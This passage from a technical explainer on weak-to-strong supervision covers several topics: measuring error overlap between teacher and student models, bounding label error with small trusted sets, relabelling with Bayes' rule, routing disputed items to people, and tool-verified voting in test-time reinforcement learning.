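*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the same identity to check whether an updated model is worse than the one it replaces. Two models that disagree on 2% of questions can't differ by more than two percentage points in accuracy, so some updates need no labels. Where labels were necessary, the method used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when labelling questions at random. The method also allows for repeated checking. An ordinary 95% margin holds only for one check at a sample size chosen beforehand, so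 a developer who keeps checking and stops at the first good result will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

The disagreements provide no information about errors that student and teacher share. In the table, the 15% of answers on which they disagree are the same in both cases, but the answers on which they agree differ in quality.

| | 98% of agreed answers right | 70% of agreed answers right |
|---|---|---|
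| Teacher's accuracy | 87.8% | 64.0% |
| Student's accuracy | 92.3% | 68.5% |
| Student's advantage | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Teacher's errors that the student corrects | 74% | 25% |
| Teacher's errors that the student repeats | 14% | 71% |

A developer therefore has to check some agreements too. If 300 randomly chosen agreements contain no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate among all agreements is below 1%. The sample could still miss a rare blind spot, so it makes sense to sample separately from each topic or kind of question.

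A student that repeats its teacher's error may have made the same error before it saw the weak labels, so repetition alone doesn't show that the error was inherited. The evidence is clearest when the student answered a question correctly before training and gives the teacher's wrong answer afterward. Some answers change by chance between training runs, so a copy of the student trained on true labels is a useful control.

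### Correcting for chance agreement

Two accurate models will often be right together even if they have nothing in common. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a measure called error consistency, originally to compare image classifiers with people, which subtracts this expected overlap:

*k* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

Here *c*_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. If models with accuracies *a* and *b* make independent errors, the expected share is *c*_exp = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors have a *c*_obs of 82% but a *k* of 0. For the earlier pair with accuracies of 70% and 80%, *k* is 0 when their errors are independent and 0.74 when they share as many errors as possible.

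If one of two equally accurate models copies the other's result on some questions and is right or wrong independently on the rest, *k* equals the share of questions copied, as Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*.

Weak-to-strong training usually produces a student that is more accurate than its teacher, which makes *k* harder to interpret. With a teacher at 80% accuracy and a student at 90%, *k* can't exceed 0.62, and it reaches that value when the teacher shares all of the student's errors. A developer could mistake this for moderate overlap. The measure is also noisy. Klein and colleagues found that its 95% confidence interval is still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions. When the student and teacher differ in accuracy, the share of the teacher's errors that the student repeats is easier to interpret than *k*.

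Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as a match. The measure that Goel and colleagues developed, CAPA, doesn't, and it uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers. It has the same form as *k*, but the observed agreement is the average over questions of

Σ_o *p*₁(*o*) *p*₂(*o*)

where *p*₁(*o*) and *p*₂(*o*) are the probabilities that the two models give to option *o*. This is the chance that they would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. It needs no true answers. The correction for chance does, because it depends on how much probability each model gives to the right option.

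CAPA can also help a developer choose a teacher before training. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, Goel and colleagues found that students gained more from weak labels when their errors overlapped less with the teacher's. The correlation between overlap and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models, so low overlap by itself is only a modest predictor of gain.

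AI judges can agree more with one another without becoming more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an AI editor clarified the grading instructions for a panel of five AI judges without using any human labels. The judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with people did not increase.

### Setting a threshold with a small trusted set

Filters that rely on confidence, or on a score from a trained predictor, need a cut-off. A developer can choose one, apply the filter to a random sample of questions with trusted answers, and count the wrong labels among those it keeps. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far the true error rate can lie above the observed one. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

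true error ≤ observed error + √(ln(1/*δ*) / (2*n*))

where *n* is the number of trusted items that the filter keeps. Suppose it keeps 500 and 25 of them, or 5%, have wrong labels. For 95% confidence, *δ* is 0.05 and the added term is √(3.00 / 1,000), or 5.5 points, so the true error rate is at most 10.5%. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it ignores how rare the errors are. An exact calculation for counts of errors gives about 7%.

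The 500 are the items left after filtering. To keep errors below 10%, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a filter that retained 16.1% of its pool. Ending up with 500 items after a filter that strict would require about 3,100 trusted answers.

The bound also assumes that the developer fixed the threshold before looking at these results. Someone who tries 20 thresholds and picks the best will tend to pick one that did well partly by chance. Dividing *δ* by 20 corrects for this and raises the bound for a threshold that keeps 500 items from 10.5% to 12.7%.

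Experiments by Li and colleagues show how much this caution matters. They accepted JEV's verdict when its confidence passed a threshold and sent the other items to a stronger model, aiming to lose no more than two points of accuracy compared with using the stronger model for everything. With about 100 labelled items, choosing the lowest threshold whose measured loss was within two points carried a risk of about 45% that the real loss exceeded two points. Requiring a pessimistic estimate of the loss to be within two points cut that risk to about 5%.

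Any such bound can fail when the data changes. Suppose 90% of the kept items are easy and 10% are hard, and the labels are wrong for 2% of the easy items and 32% of the hard ones. The overall error rate is 5%. If half the kept items in the next batch are hard, the rate rises to 17%, even though the filter and the teacher haven't changed. A developer who can tell easy items from hard ones can set a separate threshold for each group. But if the teacher starts to make a new kind of error within a group, the developer can detect it only with new trusted answers.

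Li and colleagues encountered this problem when they chose one threshold from 96 labelled pairs, two-thirds of them from RewardBench. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger model, the threshold of 0.7 gained 0.8 points on new RewardBench pairs and lost 4.8 on the harder JudgeBench. In a separate analysis with GPT-6 as the stronger model, staying within half a point of its accuracy required a threshold of 0.99 on JudgeBench, 0.8 on the evidence questions, and no threshold on RewardBench.

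### Weighting and relabelling

Training can weight each example in proportion to the estimated probability that its label is right, which is a milder response to doubtful labels than discarding the examples. Uzunoğlu and colleagues mention this as another use for their trust scores, though they tested only filtering.

Weighting works well when doubtful labels are still right more often than not. If the teacher gets 60 of 100 similar questions right, a strict filter discards all 100, but a student that learns the majority answer from them would learn the right one. If the teacher gets only 30 right, weighting each label by 0.3 gives the wrong answer a total weight of 21 and the right answer 9. The student still learns the mistake, only more slowly, so it would be better to drop the group.

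A developer can also replace the label, using Bayes' rule to combine the two models' answers. Suppose the teacher says A on a two-option question of a kind where it errs 30% of the time, and before training the student gave B a probability of 90%. If B is right, the teacher has made an error, which has a probability of 30%. If A is right, the teacher has answered correctly, which has a probability of 70%. So

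P(B is right) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 = 79%

The student can then train on "79% B, 21% A" instead of on A alone. An agreement filter would have dropped this question, even though the new label probably corrects the teacher's mistake. The EM posterior in the study by Wen and colleagues combines the two models in a similar way.

The calculation assumes that the student is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. If it is overconfident and is right only 60% of the time, the probability that B is right is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28), or 39%, and the new label is more likely to be wrong than the one it replaced. In general, B is the more probable answer only if the student's real accuracy on such questions is higher than the teacher's, which here is 70%. An overconfident student therefore does the most damage where the teacher is fairly good, because it replaces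 labels that were probably right.

Models can still be this overconfident. Li and colleagues had three models judge whether general answers contained false claims, without a reference text. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels 56% of the time, hardly better than guessing, but its average confidence was 96%.

A developer can use a small trusted set to measure how often the student is right at each level of confidence, then use that figure in place of the student's reported confidence. But the correction may not work on other data. Li and colleagues fitted a standard correction to JEV's verdicts on each of three tests. This correction makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by one constant factor. On new questions from the same tests, it improved the probabilities for one test and made them worse for the other two. The fitting sets were small, which probably explains part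 of the failure.

Bayes' rule in this form also assumes that the two models err independently. If both answer A in the example, with the student at 90%, the formula gives A a probability of 95%. That figure is far too high if the same feature of the question, such as the length of an answer, misled both models. Relabelling can correct the teacher only where the student disagrees, and when both make the same error, it increases confidence in the wrong label.

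### Training only on disagreements

An older paper, *Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2017), trained two neural networks side by side and updated both only on examples where their predictions differed, using the noisy label as the target. Late in ordinary training, a network already fits most of the correct labels, so the wrong ones cause a growing share of its updates. The method skips most mislabelled examples because two good networks will usually agree on them.

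The test was to tell men from women in photographs of faces. The training labels came from a service that guesses gender from first names, which makes mistakes on names that both men and women have. Both networks first trained normally for 5,000 steps, then trained for another 25,000 on examples where they disagreed.

| | Best accuracy during training | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.2% | 88.9% |
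| Updating on disagreements | 93.6% | 92.2% |

Most of the final benefit came from avoiding the late decline. On a cleaner version of the data, the final scores were much closer, at 93.7% and 92.8%.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also prove that the method can fail badly, using an example in which learning about one input has no effect on any other. If both networks start at random, they give the same wrong answer on about a quarter of the inputs. Because they never disagree on those inputs, they never learn from them, and the errors remain however long training lasts. The networks therefore need some ordinary training first.

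The disagreements here are between two students. If a student is already better than its teacher, training on the questions where the two disagree, using the teacher's labels, would be a mistake. In the earlier example, where they disagree on 15% of questions, only 30% of the teacher's labels on those questions would be right. These questions are useful mainly for finding where a better label would help most.

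### Sending disputed questions to people

A person can supply the better label. How much this helps again depends on how many errors the teacher and student share. Suppose people correctly settle every disagreement in the earlier examples, which had 1,000 two-option questions, a teacher with 70% accuracy and a student with 80%.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions sent to people | 380 | 100 |
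| Purity if disagreements are dropped | 90.3% | 77.8% |
| Purity if people settle them | 94.0% | 80.0% |
| Wrong labels that remain | 60 | 200 |

People see every question where the teacher or the student could learn from the other, but they see none of the 200 that both models get wrong unless the developer also sends them some questions on which the models agree.

Li and colleagues tested the same kind of routing with GPT-6 in place of a person. On 1,610 new pairs of responses, they sent GPT-6 the 31.5% on which JEV was least confident, which contained 85% of JEV's errors. Accuracy rose from 90.9% to 93.4%, slightly above the 92.5% that GPT-6 reached alone. But in a larger set of 4,850 items, JEV reported complete confidence on 2,332, and on all but two of these, JEV and GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong. About 50 of the 2,332 were errors according to the benchmark's labels. Some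 of those labels are probably wrong, but sending only the less confident items to GPT-6 could not have fixed any real errors among the 50.

People who review a model's answers should give their own before they see the model's. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to tag quotations from community discussions with themes, some with suggestions from GPT-4 and some without. They used the workers' majority labels to grade GPT-4. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against labels from unassisted workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions did not save the workers time. The task was subjective and the workers were not experts, so specialists checking facts may be harder to sway.

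Some recent audits don't take this precaution. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people re-examined up to 100 items on which the benchmark label and two models' answers did not all agree, and they could read both models' reasons. If the two people still disagreed, a majority vote that included both models' answers decided the correct answer. The models could therefore influence the answers used to grade them.

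*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) used a stricter procedure. Two people independently labelled all 120 recorded runs of AI agents without seeing any automated verdict, so the runs on which automated evaluators agreed got the same scrutiny as the rest. They disagreed about some aspect of 62 runs and settled these disagreements in a meeting, with written reasons. They found it especially hard to agree on whether an agent had complied with a policy, even though both had read the same policy document.

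Such cases may have no single right label. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of AI judges of software engineering work, recommends reporting them separately and leaving them to human reviewers. On one set of contested items, GPT-4 had seemed to match the pooled human labels significantly better than people matched one another, but its lead was no longer significant against a comparable human baseline. A supervisor trained to give one firm verdict on such items would learn to be more certain than its human teachers were.

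### Breaking a false consensus with outside evidence

If the teacher, the student and the reviewers all make the same error, correcting it takes evidence that doesn't depend on their opinions. In a dispute about code, running the code can provide that evidence. For example, calling each version of the list-averaging function on an empty list shows which one crashes.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, published in March 2026, applies this idea to the majority vote in test-time reinforcement learning.

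1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question, as before.
2. A second model, the verifier, turns each solution into a short Python program.
3. The program runs, and the solution passes if the result matches its final answer.
4. A solution that passes gets five votes, and any other gets one.
5. The answer with the most votes becomes the label, and training proceeds as in the original method.

In the earlier case, 18 of 32 responses share a wrong answer and ten are correct. If six of the correct responses and two of the wrong ones pass the check, the correct answer wins by 34 votes to 26. If five of the wrong ones pass instead, it loses by 38 to 34. The check can therefore make some mistakes, but it has to favour correct solutions by enough to overcome the majority.

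The method beat the ordinary majority vote in all 15 combinations of five small models and three mathematics tests. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

| Test | Untrained | Majority vote | With tool verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 48.9% | 50.9% |
| MATH-500 | 32.7% | 73.0% | 74.6% |

Verification changed the label on 5% of the AIME questions, 11% of the AMC questions and 13% of the MATH-500 questions. AIME has only 30 questions, so a gain of five points there amounts to just one and a half questions. Llama-3.2-3B also improved, from 13.3% to 17.1%, which makes it less likely that the benefit is specific to Qwen models.

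Part of the gain came from having a second model check the solutions. On AIME, the verifier raised the score to 18.3% without running any code, and running the code added the other 2.5 points. The verifier solved only 1.7% of the AIME questions, so the gain is very unlikely to have come from it being better at mathematics. It was about 73% accurate at judging whether solutions were right, so dropping every solution it rejected would have discarded many correct ones. This explains why extra votes worked better.

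Consensus failed most clearly on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A small model solved 52.1% of them before training and 48.6% after training on its own majority vote. When the verifier translated each solution into logical constraints and a solver program checked them, accuracy rose to 78.5%.

Where the tool is used also matters. When the researchers let the model call the tool while writing its solutions, and kept the plain majority vote, results could be worse than with no tool. Tool-use mistakes then mixed with reasoning mistakes, and the vote included no separate check for either. A very weak verifier, with 0.5 billion parameters, also made the labels less stable than a plain vote did.

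A supervisor can use this kind of evidence for claims that a program can test, such as whether code crashes or a sum is right. Often no program can test whether a long piece of advice is sound.
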